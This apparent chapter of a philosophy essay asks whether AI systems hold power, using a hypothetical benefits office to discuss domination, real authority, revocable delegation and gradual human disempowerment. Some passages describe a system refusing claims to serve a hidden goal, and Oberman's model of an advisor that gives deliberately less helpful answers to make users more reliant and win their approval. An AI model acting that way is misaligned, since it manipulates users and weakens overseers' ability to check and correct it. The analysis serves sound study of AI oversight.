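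Pettit's awareness condition limits this to the people the mugger has noticed, but Gädeke doesn't think that solves the problem. In her view, power is dominating only if social norms or institutions support it. The law upholds a slaveholder's power, and in some societies marriage law gives a husband authority over his wife. A mugger who has only a gun and an opportunity lacks such support, so on her account he does not dominate.

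Gädeke also recognises systemic domination, in which norms and practices disempower people beyond their relation to any particular dominator. In a sexist society, a woman might avoid every man who could control her and still find that nobody takes her word seriously. If this is domination, a system without a will can contribute to it. Sparks and Jayaram accept that on such a view, republicans would have no special reason to prefer automated decisions to human ones. They appeal instead to social equality, arguing that nobody could regard a machine as a social superior. But a machine can still help to make some people socially inferior. If the benefits system wrongly refuses more than 40% of people with several jobs, others may start to treat everyone in that position as a likely cheat.

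The usual neo-republican reply is that social structures only enable agents to dominate. Slavery laws, for example, give power to slaveholders, who do the dominating. One could say the same of the benefits system and the office. This reply is most convincing when there is an identifiable agent who could act differently. It is less convincing in an example from the nineteenth-century labour movement, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A worker with no land or tools has to find an employer to earn a living. Before he finds one, no particular boss dominates him, but he already isn't free to live without a boss.

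The encyclopedia also suggests that when algorithms assign warehouse and delivery workers' tasks, cut their hours or dismiss them, the workers may have something like a master even though no agent dominates them. Muldoon and Raekstad blame the bosses in very similar workplaces. We can decide between these accounts by asking what the managers could change. If they could give workers longer breaks by altering a setting, they dominate the workers through the algorithm. If they couldn't change its standards even if they wanted to, the structural account becomes more plausible.

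Republicans also worry that looser definitions would make domination unavoidable, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "cheap domination". The political scientist Keith Dowding pointed out that, for any person, some group of others could always stop them from doing something by joining forces. If that possibility counted as domination, everyone would be dominated all the time, and nobody could reasonably complain of it as an injustice.

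Pettit answers by distinguishing what an existing agent can do from the mere possibility that such an agent will come to exist. Strangers in a café could in principle combine against a newcomer, but usually there is no group with the power to do so. But if the other customers are hostile racists and each knows that the rest would back him up, they already have power over the newcomer, even if they leave him alone.

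*Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas, 2025) concludes that all citizens of digital societies suffer domination. People increasingly depend on AI systems for their basic liberties, the freedoms they need to function as equals in society. Maas argues that ineffective regulation leaves nobody able to hold these systems to account, which creates a relation of domination between the AI and the people subject to it. Better regulation could end this domination. But Maas follows Pettit's account, on which the dominator must be an agent, and many of these systems may not be agents. The companies that run them would then be more plausible dominators.

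Claimants can have a grievance even if they cannot identify a dominator. Pettit says people may complain about an injustice to a bystander who can put things right, such as the state, without blaming it for causing the problem. A claimant could therefore demand that the government fix the benefits system without first proving that the system, the office or the vendor dominates her.

### Actual and possible divergence

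Suppose the benefits office could choose between two systems. The first has always decided exactly as the office wants, but nobody could correct it if it stopped doing so. The second gets 300 of its 10,000 monthly decisions wrong, and staff correct every mistake the same day.

The second system diverges far more, but the first is more like the kindly master. If it is an agent and aware of its position, it has an uncontrolled capacity to refuse people money, and its good record doesn't remove that capacity. The instrument argument implies the same, because it ties power to the ability to slack, which an agent can have without ever using it.

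Many people would still choose the first system. The second makes 3,600 mistakes a year, although each lasts less than a day. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the first system begins to fail during the year and then makes 300 mistakes a month that nobody can correct. The expected number of lasting mistakes by the end of the year is at most 36. Someone who cares only about expected harm could reasonably accept that risk. Jeremy Waldron, whom Gädeke quotes, objects to Pettit that "it is the prospect of interference, not the mere potential, that is important". Pettit replies that the probability of interference is one reason for concern, and that being under an agent's power is a separate one, however unlikely the agent is to use that power.

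Waldron may be right about which system to choose, but that doesn't tell us which one holds power. An absolute monarch who almost never interferes may be preferable to a meddling town council, but is still more powerful.

Correction by the office also doesn't give claimants control. If staff correct the second system only when they feel like it, claimants depend on their goodwill, and the office rather than the system has uncontrolled power over them. To escape domination altogether, claimants would need a way to make the office correct mistakes, such as an enforceable right of appeal.

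A system can therefore hold power without diverging from the office, but divergence is useful evidence about who has control. While the first system and the office agree, nobody can tell whether the system is following the office or just happens to decide as the office would. The difference appears when the office changes its mind, for example by deciding that two addresses should no longer count as a sign of fraud. If the system keeps refusing such claims, the office did not have control before and the earlier agreement was luck. The second system gives staff about 300 chances a month to find out whether their corrections work.

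### What is possible for a system with fixed weights

A kind master might become cruel. It is less clear in what sense a system with fixed weights could start refusing people. If it runs without randomness, it will always make the same decision on identical files.

That sense of "could" is too strict for judging power. Given the exact state of his brain, perhaps the master couldn't have acted differently either, but that wouldn't make his slave any freer. Pettit asks whether the agent would interfere if its will turned against someone. For an AI system, the closest equivalent is whether some change in its circumstances would lead it to act against claimants in pursuit of its goal, with nobody able to stop it.

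Fixed weights do not rule this out. They determine how the system would respond to every possible file, including kinds it has never received. A new law or an unusual family arrangement might therefore lead to decisions nobody has seen before, even though the system hasn't changed. Checking past decisions can only partly rule this out. If the office checks 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar files is below about 0.1%. That still allows almost 10 mistakes a month, and the check doesn't cover kinds of files that have yet to arrive.

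Why the system might diverge matters here, even if it never does. Suppose the system would misread dates on a new form. This error puts claimants at risk, but the system has no more power over them than a faulty calculator has. If instead it would refuse claims on the new form to serve a hidden goal, it already has something like the master's capacity to interfere. An office that sees only good decisions on the old form cannot tell these cases apart.

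The vendor might also change the weights. If it can do so whenever it likes, it has power over claimants now, even if it never makes a change. But the possibility of a harmful update doesn't mean that the present system dominates anyone. Gädeke describes a similar distinction in Pettit's work, between a villain with a gun in the park and one who has left his gun at home, who might dominate people later but doesn't yet.

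Permanently fixing the weights might even prevent domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, for Pettit, a powerful agent's self-restraint doesn't reduce domination unless it disables the agent, as a deep-seated neurosis might. A master's promise to be gentle therefore wouldn't reduce his domination, though a phobia that made him unable to hurt anyone could. Sparrow doubts that an AI hardwired never to want to harm us would still be an agent. Luck answers that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

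If Luck is right, a system could be an agent and decide thousands of claims without dominating anyone, as long as no file or change of circumstances would lead it to turn against claimants and nobody could alter its weights at will. Nobody can currently establish this by inspecting a large model's weights. Locking the weights would also preserve any existing faults and prevent the office from retraining the system when the law changed.

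## Unchecked discretion and real authority

Organisations often let an AI system make recommendations and a person make the final decisions. Suppose the benefits office adopts this procedure. An official signs all 10,000 decisions each month, but she studies the file in only 2% of cases and approves the system's recommendation in the rest. She has the right to decide every claim, but the system determines most outcomes.

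### Power as discretion

The sociologist Barry Barnes argued in 1988 that to have power is to have discretion over a capacity for action, and that authority is power without the discretion. This reversed the usual view that authority is power plus something else, such as legitimacy or the consent of those who obey. Barnes thought that someone with only authority has less than someone with power, because they passively carry out what the person with power wants. A clerk who looks up payments in a fixed table has authority in this sense, because his decisions affect claimants' incomes but whoever writes the table has the power.

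In the benefits office, the capacity is the ability to pay or refuse money. The official formally has discretion over it, but she uses that discretion in only 200 cases. In the other 9,800, the system's reading of the evidence determines whether money is paid. On Barnes's view, she is close to being an authority for the system's power, which is odd because the system works for her.

Lazar's rough test for power is more detailed, and he adds that the agency it requires is quite different from moral agency or consciousness. The benefits system can have a substantial effect on claimants, and it can do otherwise, at least in the sense that it pays some people and refuses others. Whether it holds power therefore depends mainly on his remaining condition, that the system is not under another agent's effective control. Effective control could mean that the official can overrule the system, which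 she can do for all 10,000 recommendations, or that she knows enough to tell when she should, which is true in only 200 cases.

### A model of real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled this gap between the right to decide and effective control. In their basic model, a principal has the right to choose one of several projects or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates them, and some would be so bad that nobody would choose blindly. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. There are three possible results:

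- With probability *E*, the principal knows the projects and picks the one she likes best, whatever the agent recommends.
- With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, only the agent knows them. He recommends the one he likes best, and she approves it. Aghion and Tirole call this real authority, and the agent has it even if she would have picked the same project.
- With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*), neither knows, and they do nothing.

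Suppose the benefits system finds enough evidence to recommend a decision in 90% of claims, so *e* = 0.9, and a claim stays pending if neither the system nor the official has enough evidence to decide it. With *E* = 0.02, the system has real authority with probability 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882. The table also shows what would happen if officials studied half the files.

| Files studied | Official settles | System settles | Pending |
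|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 8,820 | 980 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 |

Even in the second case, the system has real authority over 45% of claims.

The principal approves recommendations she hasn't examined because the agent's aims are close enough to her own. In a simple version of the model, this closeness is α, the probability that both prefer the same project. Aghion and Tirole assume that α is above zero and that the agent's favourite project never harms the principal, so approving it is better than doing nothing. In a benefits office, mistakes do harm, so a probability above zero isn't enough. If a wrong decision does five times as much harm as a right one does good, the official should sign unread recommendations only if more than five in six are right. The system is right 97% of the time, so she should sign, even though about 265 of the 8,820 decisions it settles will be wrong.

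The model also implies that a better agent tends to get more real authority. The principal investigates until the cost of a little more investigation equals (1 − α*e*)*B*, where *B* is the value of her favourite project. With α = 0.97 and *e* = 0.9, 1 − α*e* is about 0.13. If the system were right only 70% of the time (α = 0.7), it would be 0.37, and studying a file would be worth nearly three times as much. It is therefore sensible for an office to check a good system less than a bad one, but the office also gives up more of the decisions by doing so.

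An official who hasn't studied a file can still use her formal authority. Aghion and Tirole note that a principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent rules out the harmful options, provided the principal can verify what the agent says. For example, the official could demand a copy of the payslip the system relied on, but a fluent explanation she couldn't check would not help.

She could also let decisions take effect and reverse some of them later. In the version of the model that allows this, the principal reverses a decision only when the loss exceeds the cost of intervening. Suppose a reversal costs £200 in staff time and the system underpays 2,000 people by £150 each. An office that weighs each case separately will reverse none of the decisions, although the claimants lose £300,000 in total. Lazar makes a related point about power over groups. Someone who could shift every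 voter's opinion by a fraction of a percent would have very little power over any one of them, but might decide a close election.

Organisations can lose real authority without anyone intending it. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the causes. For instance, company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it. Several superiors may also supervise less than a single superior would, because each gets only part of the benefit of stepping in. A system that answers to an office, a ministry and a vendor could easily end up with too little supervision for this reason.

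### Removing the agent's private benefit

The agent in the model investigates because his favourite project gives him a private benefit *b*, such as perks, better career prospects or less work. He puts in effort until its marginal cost equals (1 − *E*)*b*. If *b* is zero, he makes no effort, so *e* is zero and he has no real authority, however little the principal checks. Taken literally, this result supports the instrument argument.

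But the result holds only if effort is a burden to the agent. The office pays for the system's computing time, and the system reads every file whether or not it gains anything. If *e* therefore stays at 0.9, the system's real authority is still (1 − *E*)*e*, which does not depend on *b*. Aghion and Tirole also take effort as given in one part of their analysis.

Other results do depend on *b*. A human agent investigates less when the principal is more likely to overrule him. Suppose his marginal cost of effort is proportional to *e*/(1 − *e*), and that he reaches *e* = 0.9 when the principal studies 2% of files. If she studies half of them, he cuts his effort to about 0.82, which leaves him with real authority over 41% of claims. The AI system's effort stays at 0.9, which leaves it with real authority over 45%. Closer checking therefore reduces initiative in a human workforce but not in an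 AI system, so an office that uses the system has less excuse for checking so little.

A human agent may also withhold information that would help the principal investigate, if he expects to benefit from getting his own way. A system with no private benefit lacks this reason for secrecy, though it also has no reason to volunteer information. In variant C, an emergent goal could take the place of *b*. If officials would reject that goal, their ignorance would help the system pursue it, just as it helps a self-interested agent get his own way.

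Removing the private benefit also removes the agent's basis for choosing. The human agent recommends the project he likes best, while a system without a stake recommends whatever its training disposes it to recommend. The formula identifies whose information settles a claim, and it gives 0.882 for variants A, B and C. The welcome test requires the system to favour the result, which the formula does not measure. Someone who thinks power depends on preferences can therefore accept every number in the table and still deny that the error-prone system has power.

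### Whether human approval is a real check

The model assumes that a principal who investigates successfully learns everything she needs to know. A real reviewer may open a file, read the system's summary and miss a mistake. The office could measure how often this happens by planting errors. If officials looked at every file but caught only 20 of 100 planted errors, *E* would be closer to 0.2 than to 1, and the system would have real authority over about 72% of claims.

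In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined how people use an AI assistant's advice by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to rate each conversation for its potential to give a user false beliefs, value judgements that are not really the user's own, or actions at odds with the user's values. Severe ratings were rare. The most common, for false beliefs, applied to 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development.

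When users left personal decisions to the assistant, it often wrote complete messages for them, which they apparently sent word for word. Users in these conversations very often accepted what the assistant gave them and relatively rarely pushed back. About 0.018% of all conversations, or roughly 270, showed signs that someone had acted against their own values. Some users sent partners or relatives messages the assistant had drafted, then came back with regrets such as "it wasn't me".

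Users rarely pushed back, but this is weak evidence about human review in general. Sharma and colleagues looked for pushback in conversations they had already selected for heavy delegation. These users wanted help with their own lives and were not checking decisions for an employer. Deferring to advice also does not necessarily disempower anyone, as when a patient follows a good doctor.

Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, which is more worrying for an office that relies on approval. They acknowledge that this may reflect a lasting wish to defer. Even so, if people are at least as pleased when they hand over their judgement as when they use it, their approval is poor evidence that they are still judging for themselves.

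*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) shows how this could become a strategy. In its model, a person follows an advisor's recommendation with some probability, called reliance, and otherwise does what they would have done without it. In each round the advisor can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that makes the person more reliant. The less helpful answer earns less approval now but more later, because a reliant person questions the advisor less and approves more readily.

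In one of Oberman's examples, each such message closes 1% of the gap between the person's current reliance and total reliance. Each message lowers approval by 0.1 units, full reliance would add 1 unit per round, and the advisor values each round 5% less than the one before. If reliance starts at zero and never fades, the advisor does best to build it for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice about 47% of the time. If a memory wipe resets reliance after every 15 rounds, the advisor gains nothing overall by building it, but it does gain if the wipe comes after every 16.

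No single message in this example does much harm, so a safety test that checked messages one at a time would miss the problem. Human approval is also a weak check, because relying on the system makes people more likely to approve. An office would therefore be mistaken to judge its system by how rarely officials overrule it.

Oberman offers a deliberately simple model and no data on people. The model applies to an advisor that seeks approval over a long relationship, which a benefits system may not do. It also leaves out a common way of using advice, which is to treat it as information. For example, a driver may infer from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route, neither obeying the advisor nor ignoring it.

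### The people behind the system

One answer is that people always hold the power over the unread claims. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, describe technology as a relationship between groups of people, with the technology in between. On this view humans are "always the real parties in interest", so the office and the vendor have a relationship with the claimant through the machine.

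Ayres and Balkin want the law to be able to hold these people liable for what an AI program does on their behalf, for careless design, training or supervision, or for offering others a program that creates foreseeable risks. When several companies build a system in stages, each would have duties that match its part. Nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one, so an office that had to take reasonable care when clerks decided claims would still have to take it when an AI program decides them.

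This argument is about responsibility, which can differ from power. The law sometimes makes people pay for harm they could not have prevented. Having to compensate a claimant for a mistake in an unread file would not show that the office controlled the decision.

But liability can change who has control. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal with more at stake investigates more. If each wrong refusal cost the office £5,000 in compensation, it would have good reason to study more than 2% of the files, and the system's real authority would shrink. So the view that people hold the power may be partly wrong about the benefits office today, but become more accurate if legislators act on it by making the office liable.

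### The system itself

Lazar thinks the claim that AI systems themselves exercise power will become less controversial. He calls dialogue systems such as ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems with power over their users. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They do not claim that these systems are conscious or persons, but compare them to companies. Nobody thought a company had a soul, but the law came to treat companies as actors because others were already negotiating with them and regulating them.

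Under one proposed test, something is an actor if others must arrange their behaviour around its operations, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. A market fails the test because it only combines many participants' behaviour and makes no decisions of its own. An automated fraud detector may pass, since a bank freezes accounts in response to it and customers have to deal with the result.

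Benefits claimants have good reason to see the system as having power over them, since they tidy their files to suit it, live with its refusals and have no way around it. But a traffic light seems to pass the test too. Drivers arrange their journeys around it, treat a red signal as requiring a response and cannot override it. Unlike a market, it is also a separate device with identifiable outputs. Few people would say that it has power over drivers, because the city's engineers decide how it works.

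Lazar's condition about effective control handles the traffic light better. It also shows that "cannot easily override" depends on who is trying. A claimant cannot override the benefits system, but the official can, at least in the files she studies. *The Digital Gorilla* is therefore convincing about how such systems affect the people who have to deal with them, but less convincing about whether the power belongs to the system or to someone higher up.

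The same difficulty affects Lazar's own example. He notes that when developers train a chatbot to refuse certain requests, they are in effect using the model to govern its users. By his condition about control, the power behind those refusals should belong to the developers. The chatbot is a better candidate for holding power when it gives advice that its developers neither chose nor could have foreseen, and gives it to more people than they could supervise.

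### Divided power

Perhaps no single party holds all the power. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the idea of real authority to companies that buy AI advice. Managers may keep the right to sign off on decisions, but the system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs. The vendor trained the system towards certain values before selling it, and the company cannot undo that training. Park calls this stacked delegation, because the company delegates judgement to a system whose limits a third party has set.

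Park describes those limits mathematically. Training leaves a system with a budget for how far instructions can move its recommendations, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose a system chooses between two options and, under neutral wording, picks its favourite with probability *p*. The budget needed to bring the two options level is:

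−½ ln[4*p*(1 − *p*)]

This comes to 0.51 if *p* is 0.9, 1.61 if it is 0.99 and 2.76 if it is 0.999. With a budget of 1, a company might talk the system out of the first recommendation but not the other two.

Park also tested language models on scenarios in which changed circumstances gave a legitimate reason to reverse a recommendation. He compared versions of Meta's Llama from before and after such training and found the trained version much less able to switch. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid. The training also changed which groups' interests a model's advice favored, so it did not make the advice neutral.

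If the benefits office buys such a system, different parties settle different things:

| What needs settling | Who settles it |
|---|---|
| Which recommendations the office can obtain from the system | The vendor, through training |
| How many files to study, and whether to keep the system | The office's managers |
| The outcome in the files she studies | The official |
| How to read the evidence in the other files | The system |

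Lazar's measures of power help to compare these shares. He distinguishes its degree (how much it affects someone), its scope (how much of their life it covers) and its concentration (how many people it covers). The official may have as much power over a claimant whose file she studies as the system has over any other claimant, but the system has power over far more people. If 50 offices of the same size bought the same model, the vendor's training would affect 500,000 claims a month, while each office's managers would control at most 2% of them.

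Because the power is divided, both the vendor and the office can truthfully deny having chosen a particular refusal. But the division doesn't settle whether the last row of the table describes power. Someone who thinks that power requires a preference will leave that entry blank unless the system favours one reading of the evidence over another.

### Power that nobody holds

A blank entry would mean that part of the office's power had disappeared. Lazar opens his chapter with a 1926 passage in which the philosopher John Dewey wrote that our instruments can become our masters. A tool then seems to pursue purposes, though it has none, because the people who made it haven't decided what they want it used for.

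Suppose the caseworkers who used to interpret the evidence have left, and the official signs what she is given. The system treats having two addresses as a sign of fraud. A new minister wants this to stop, but the managers don't know how to change it, and every correction the vendor tries produces other mistakes. The system has no preference for either outcome. Ten years earlier, a minister could have issued an instruction and the caseworkers would have followed it. Ministers have since lost that ability, and nobody else has gained it.

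Whether people must lose power if AI systems gain it depends on the kind of power. Bales argues that domination, meaning illegitimate power over someone, always requires someone who is dominated. But one party can gain power-to, the capacity to do things, without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence, while everyone else gains better health.

The same distinction implies that power-to can be lost without anyone else gaining it. If a town loses the only plans of its drains, it can no longer prevent floods, but nobody else has acquired the ability to prevent or cause them. The minister's lost control over benefits is a loss of this kind. Bales mentions a similar possibility, that the spread of AI makes the world too complex for people to understand or shape. He treats this as a form of disempowerment distinct from a takeover, in which AI systems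 actively seize power. He also allows that many systems with limited goals might together deprive humanity of its influence over civilisation, even if none of them aimed to do so.

The claimants' position is harder to explain. They are no freer than they were under the caseworkers, since the system still refuses them money. If being under power always means being under someone's power, then either somebody holds that power or the claimants' complaint is about something else. A defender of the view that no one holds it can say that the claimants are now more like people on a flood plain. They have lost income and may have a claim to help, but no one has power over them. Hayward, who thinks that structures can be sources of power, could reply that people made this arrangement and could change it, unlike the weather.

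That reply also limits how often the power can belong to nobody. Dewey's phrase suggests a lack of will, which is different from a lack of ability. In the ordinary benefits office, managers could tell officials to study half the files next month, and the system's real authority would fall from 88% to 45% of claims. Managers who could do this but choose not to still have power they are not using. The power belongs to nobody only if the system itself favours no outcome and no person could restore control, even by withdrawing the system, without losses too great to bear.

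## Revocability in law and in practice

A principal may have the legal right to withdraw a delegation but be unable to use it in practice because the consequences would be too damaging.

### Powers that a principal cannot take back

A principal can normally dismiss an agent at any time. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, a principal can end an agent's authority by telling the agent, even if the two had agreed that it would continue. The principal may then owe compensation for breaking the agreement.

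The classic exception is a power "coupled with an interest", which Chief Justice John Marshall explained in the US Supreme Court's *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators* (1823). Lewis Rousmanier borrowed $1,450 from Hunt and, as security, gave him a power of attorney to sell Rousmanier's three-quarter share of a ship, the *Nereus*. After taking a second loan on similar terms, Rousmanier died insolvent with most of the debt unpaid, and the administrators of his estate forbade the sale.

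Marshall reasoned that a power to act for another person depends on that person's will, so it normally ends when they withdraw permission. Because Hunt's power secured a debt, Rousmanier could not have revoked it while he was alive. But it expired when he died, because Hunt had to sign the bill of sale in Rousmanier's name, and a dead person cannot make a sale. The power would have survived if Rousmanier had also transferred his share of the ship to Hunt, who would then have been "a principal acting in his own name".

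The "interest" in this rule is title to the property, not a stake in the outcome. Marshall noted that a person who receives property to sell for someone else's benefit has a power coupled with an interest, even though he gains nothing from the sale. The rule therefore doesn't support the instrument argument, which is about self-interest.

Under English law, the benefits system's authority would be revocable, because the system owns nothing and nobody owes it anything. According to Mondaq's *The law of agency*, Lord Sumption set two conditions for irrevocable authority: the parties must agree to it, and it must secure either a property interest of the agent's or a liability owed to the agent personally.

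American law leaves slightly more room for irrevocable powers, because the American Law Institute recognises powers held as security for a third person's benefit. Suppose the vendor lends the office the money to install the system, and the office agrees that the system will decide claims until the loan is repaid. Even if a court treated this as an irrevocable power, the power would protect the vendor's interest and end on repayment. The vendor or another legal person would also have to hold it, since an AI system is not a person in law. Without such an arrangement, the office can lawfully withdraw the system at any time, and only practical obstacles can make the system's position permanent.

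Courts are wary of irrevocable powers. In *Hawkins v. Daniel*, a Delaware judgment about the right to vote another person's shares, Laster (2022) explained that irrevocability increases the risk of divergent interests because the owner gives up the oversight that comes from being able to end the arrangement. Delaware law therefore requires especially clear wording and a holder with a sufficient interest in the subject of the arrangement. This makes an interest a qualification for holding the power, whereas economists usually treat an agent's interests as the source of the risk. One possible reason for the legal requirement is that a person with money in a company has some incentive not to ruin it, which an AI system with no interests would lack.

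Revocation may also not take full effect immediately. Under California's civil code, which FindLaw reproduces, a principal is bound by transactions that people make in good faith with a former agent before learning of the revocation. On the same principle, if the office withdrew the system on Monday but its website kept approving claims until Friday, the office might have to honour those approvals.

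### Delegation designed to last

Governments sometimes want a delegation that their successors will find hard to reverse. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, Majone (1998) attributes this to the need for credible commitments. Elected politicians hold office for a limited time, and one majority cannot bind the next. A water company cannot move its pipes elsewhere, so politicians may be tempted to force its prices below the long-run cost. A company that expects this will not invest enough. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty American states created utility commissions, and some historians think they did so to stop city governments from imposing rules that would scare off investors.

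An independent central bank works in a similar way. A government that has promised low inflation may want to cut interest rates before an election. Firms and workers who expect the cut will raise prices and wages in advance, so the promise fails even if the government meant it. People have more reason to believe the promise if an independent bank sets the rates. Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, notes that solving such credibility problems requires breaking the "ally principle", the usual advice to delegate to agents who share one's preferences. A bank that shared the government's wish for a pre-election cut would not make the promise more believable.

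Majone calls agents in this position trustees. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, quote his remark that "a trustee is an agent and something more", and add that a trustee can typically govern those who delegated to it. The European Court of Justice is a trustee when it interprets the European Union's founding treaty, because its rulings bind the member states. It is closer to an ordinary agent when it interprets a regulation, because the EU's legislators can change the regulation in response. Thatcher and Stone Sweet acknowledge that nobody has worked out exactly where an agent becomes a trustee.

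They also offer a way to describe an agent's latitude without mentioning what anyone wants:

zone of discretion = powers delegated − controls available to the principal

Powers and controls have no common unit, so the definition is a way of thinking about discretion rather than a sum that can be calculated. The benefits system's powers cover all 10,000 claims, and the controls on it include random checks, reversals, retraining and withdrawal. The office could shrink the zone of discretion by checking more files. The definition fits a system without preferences as well as it fits a central bank, but it describes only how much room the agent has. Thatcher and Stone Sweet expect preferences to affect what happens within the zone. For instance, an agent that doesn't want its decisions overturned will try to anticipate the principal's reactions.

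Central bankers do have interests. Rasmusen (1998), in *A Theory of Trustees, and Other Thoughts*, also regards them as trustees, and argues that pride, policy, place and power often motivate public trustees more than money does. But the case for an independent bank would be just as good if its officials cared only about their mandate. Such officials would still have power over borrowers and savers, like the departing official who had no stake in the claims she decided. Even selfless officials prefer some rates of inflation to others, though, so their example doesn't show that a system could hold power without favouring any outcome.

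Politicians rarely take such delegations back. *Reversing delegation?* (Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni, 2022) introduces studies of courts, central banks and regulators in Europe, Africa and Latin America, and of international bodies. Even where elected officials strongly attacked an institution's legitimacy, they did not make broad or lasting reversals of delegation, and they often gave such bodies more powers. Some used controls they already had, as when the United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body. Others did not comply, as when European governments departed from international banking standards.

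A delegation can therefore survive for decades without being irrevocable. The principals may be content with it or have easier ways to limit it than revoking it. The benefits office could also keep its system and tell officials to disregard some of the system's recommendations, but only if it still had officials who could decide those claims themselves.

### The cost of withdrawal

A small calculation shows how a legal right to withdraw can become less useful. Let *d* be the number of percentage points by which the system's refusal rate exceeds the rate the office wants. Suppose the resulting loss over the next five years is *kd*², where *k* is £0.4 million. The loss grows faster than *d* because a few wrong refusals lead to appeals, while many lead to lawsuits and a public scandal. Withdrawing the system costs *C*, which covers everything the office needs to decide claims in another way.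 The office keeps the system as long as *kd*² is no more than *C*, so the largest divergence it tolerates is:

*d* = √(*C*/*k*)

If *C* is £10 million, the limit is √25, or 5 percentage points, which allows up to 500 extra refusals among 10,000 monthly claims. If the office has dismissed its caseworkers and would have to recruit and train new ones, *C* might be £40 million. The limit is then 10 points, or 1,000 extra refusals a month. Quadrupling the cost of withdrawal doubles the divergence the office will tolerate and quadruples the loss.

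The office can react only to the divergence it notices. If it detects only half the extra refusals, it acts as if *d* were half its true size, and the limit doubles.

| Cost of withdrawal | Limit if the office sees all the divergence | Limit if it sees half |
|---|---|---|
| £10 million | 5 points | 10 points |
| £40 million | 10 points | 20 points |

Poor detection can therefore protect a system as effectively as a fourfold increase in the cost of removing it. Undetected divergence also raises that cost if the office has to reopen old cases. After two years at 500 wrong refusals a month, 12,000 people might have a claim to back payments.

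Other systems that depend on this one also make it more expensive to remove. The payment service may accept claims only in the format that the system produces, and the fraud team may have built its own software around the system's scores. The office would then have to replace or adapt several systems to remove one. Each connection may have been sensible when someone added it, and perhaps nobody kept track of how many there were.

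Competition can also raise the cost of withdrawing an AI system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies that keep strict human oversight will lose ground to those that hand more control to AI systems. Public offices have no competitors in the usual sense, but if some offices process claims for half the price, a ministry may cut every office's budget to match. An office that withdrew its system would then have to find money that the ministry no longer provides.

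The loss of skills may be the hardest to reverse. Caseworkers leave, those who stay get less practice, and fewer people train for the job. Kulveit and colleagues point out that training can decline before a system can do the work, because neither firms nor students want to invest in skills they expect machines to replace. The lack of skilled people then becomes a further reason to automate.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar process in governments that rely on very capable AI. Each crisis draws experts away from long-term work, until rebuilding the lost expertise would cost more than the institution can justify. Officials still vote and approve budgets, but they can no longer assess what they approve. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years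 with measures such as a public procedure for contesting decisions. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates from real institutions.

Some users in Sharma and colleagues' study regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. Their regret is some real-world evidence of dependence, but the study did not test whether people had become worse at writing their own messages. Managers could measure how far an office had lost its skills by having officials decide a sample of claims without the system each year and comparing their accuracy over time.

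A gradual rise in the cost of withdrawal can keep an office from ever reaching the point where it would act. Suppose withdrawal costs £10 million more each year as staff leave, while the system's divergence grows by 2 percentage points a year.

| Year | Cost of withdrawal | Divergence the office tolerates | Actual divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10 million | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 2 | £20 million | 7.1 points | 5.5 points |
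| 3 | £30 million | 8.7 points | 7.5 points |
| 4 | £40 million | 10.0 points | 9.5 points |

Each year, the office has good reason to keep the system if it considers only the next five years and takes the current cost of withdrawal as given. But the divergence in year 2 would have led it to withdraw the system if withdrawal had still cost what it did in year 1. By year 4 it faces a loss of about £36 million, which it could have avoided for £10 million if it had kept its caseworkers.

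Keeping reserve staff would also have cost money. If the office thought there was only a 10% chance that the system would diverge this badly, a possible saving of £26 million would justify spending about £2.6 million on them. A careful office might decide that this wasn't enough to pay for them. The calculation also counts only the office's losses, so an office that doesn't have to compensate claimants will probably spend too little on being able to reverse its decision.

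### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose most of their influence through "gradual disempowerment", even if no AI system seeks power and AI capabilities never jump suddenly.

They begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve human wants fairly well, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and boycotting companies. The systems also serve people because they depend on human work and thought. Around 60% of US economic output has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their work.

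If AI systems replace most of that work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike has no force if the employer doesn't need the strikers, and people without wages have less to spend. A state that raises its revenue from AI companies' profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on taxing their work. Where an economy or a state already rewards harmful outcomes, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. The losses also reinforce each other, because companies that gain from automation can use the profits to influence laws and public opinion.

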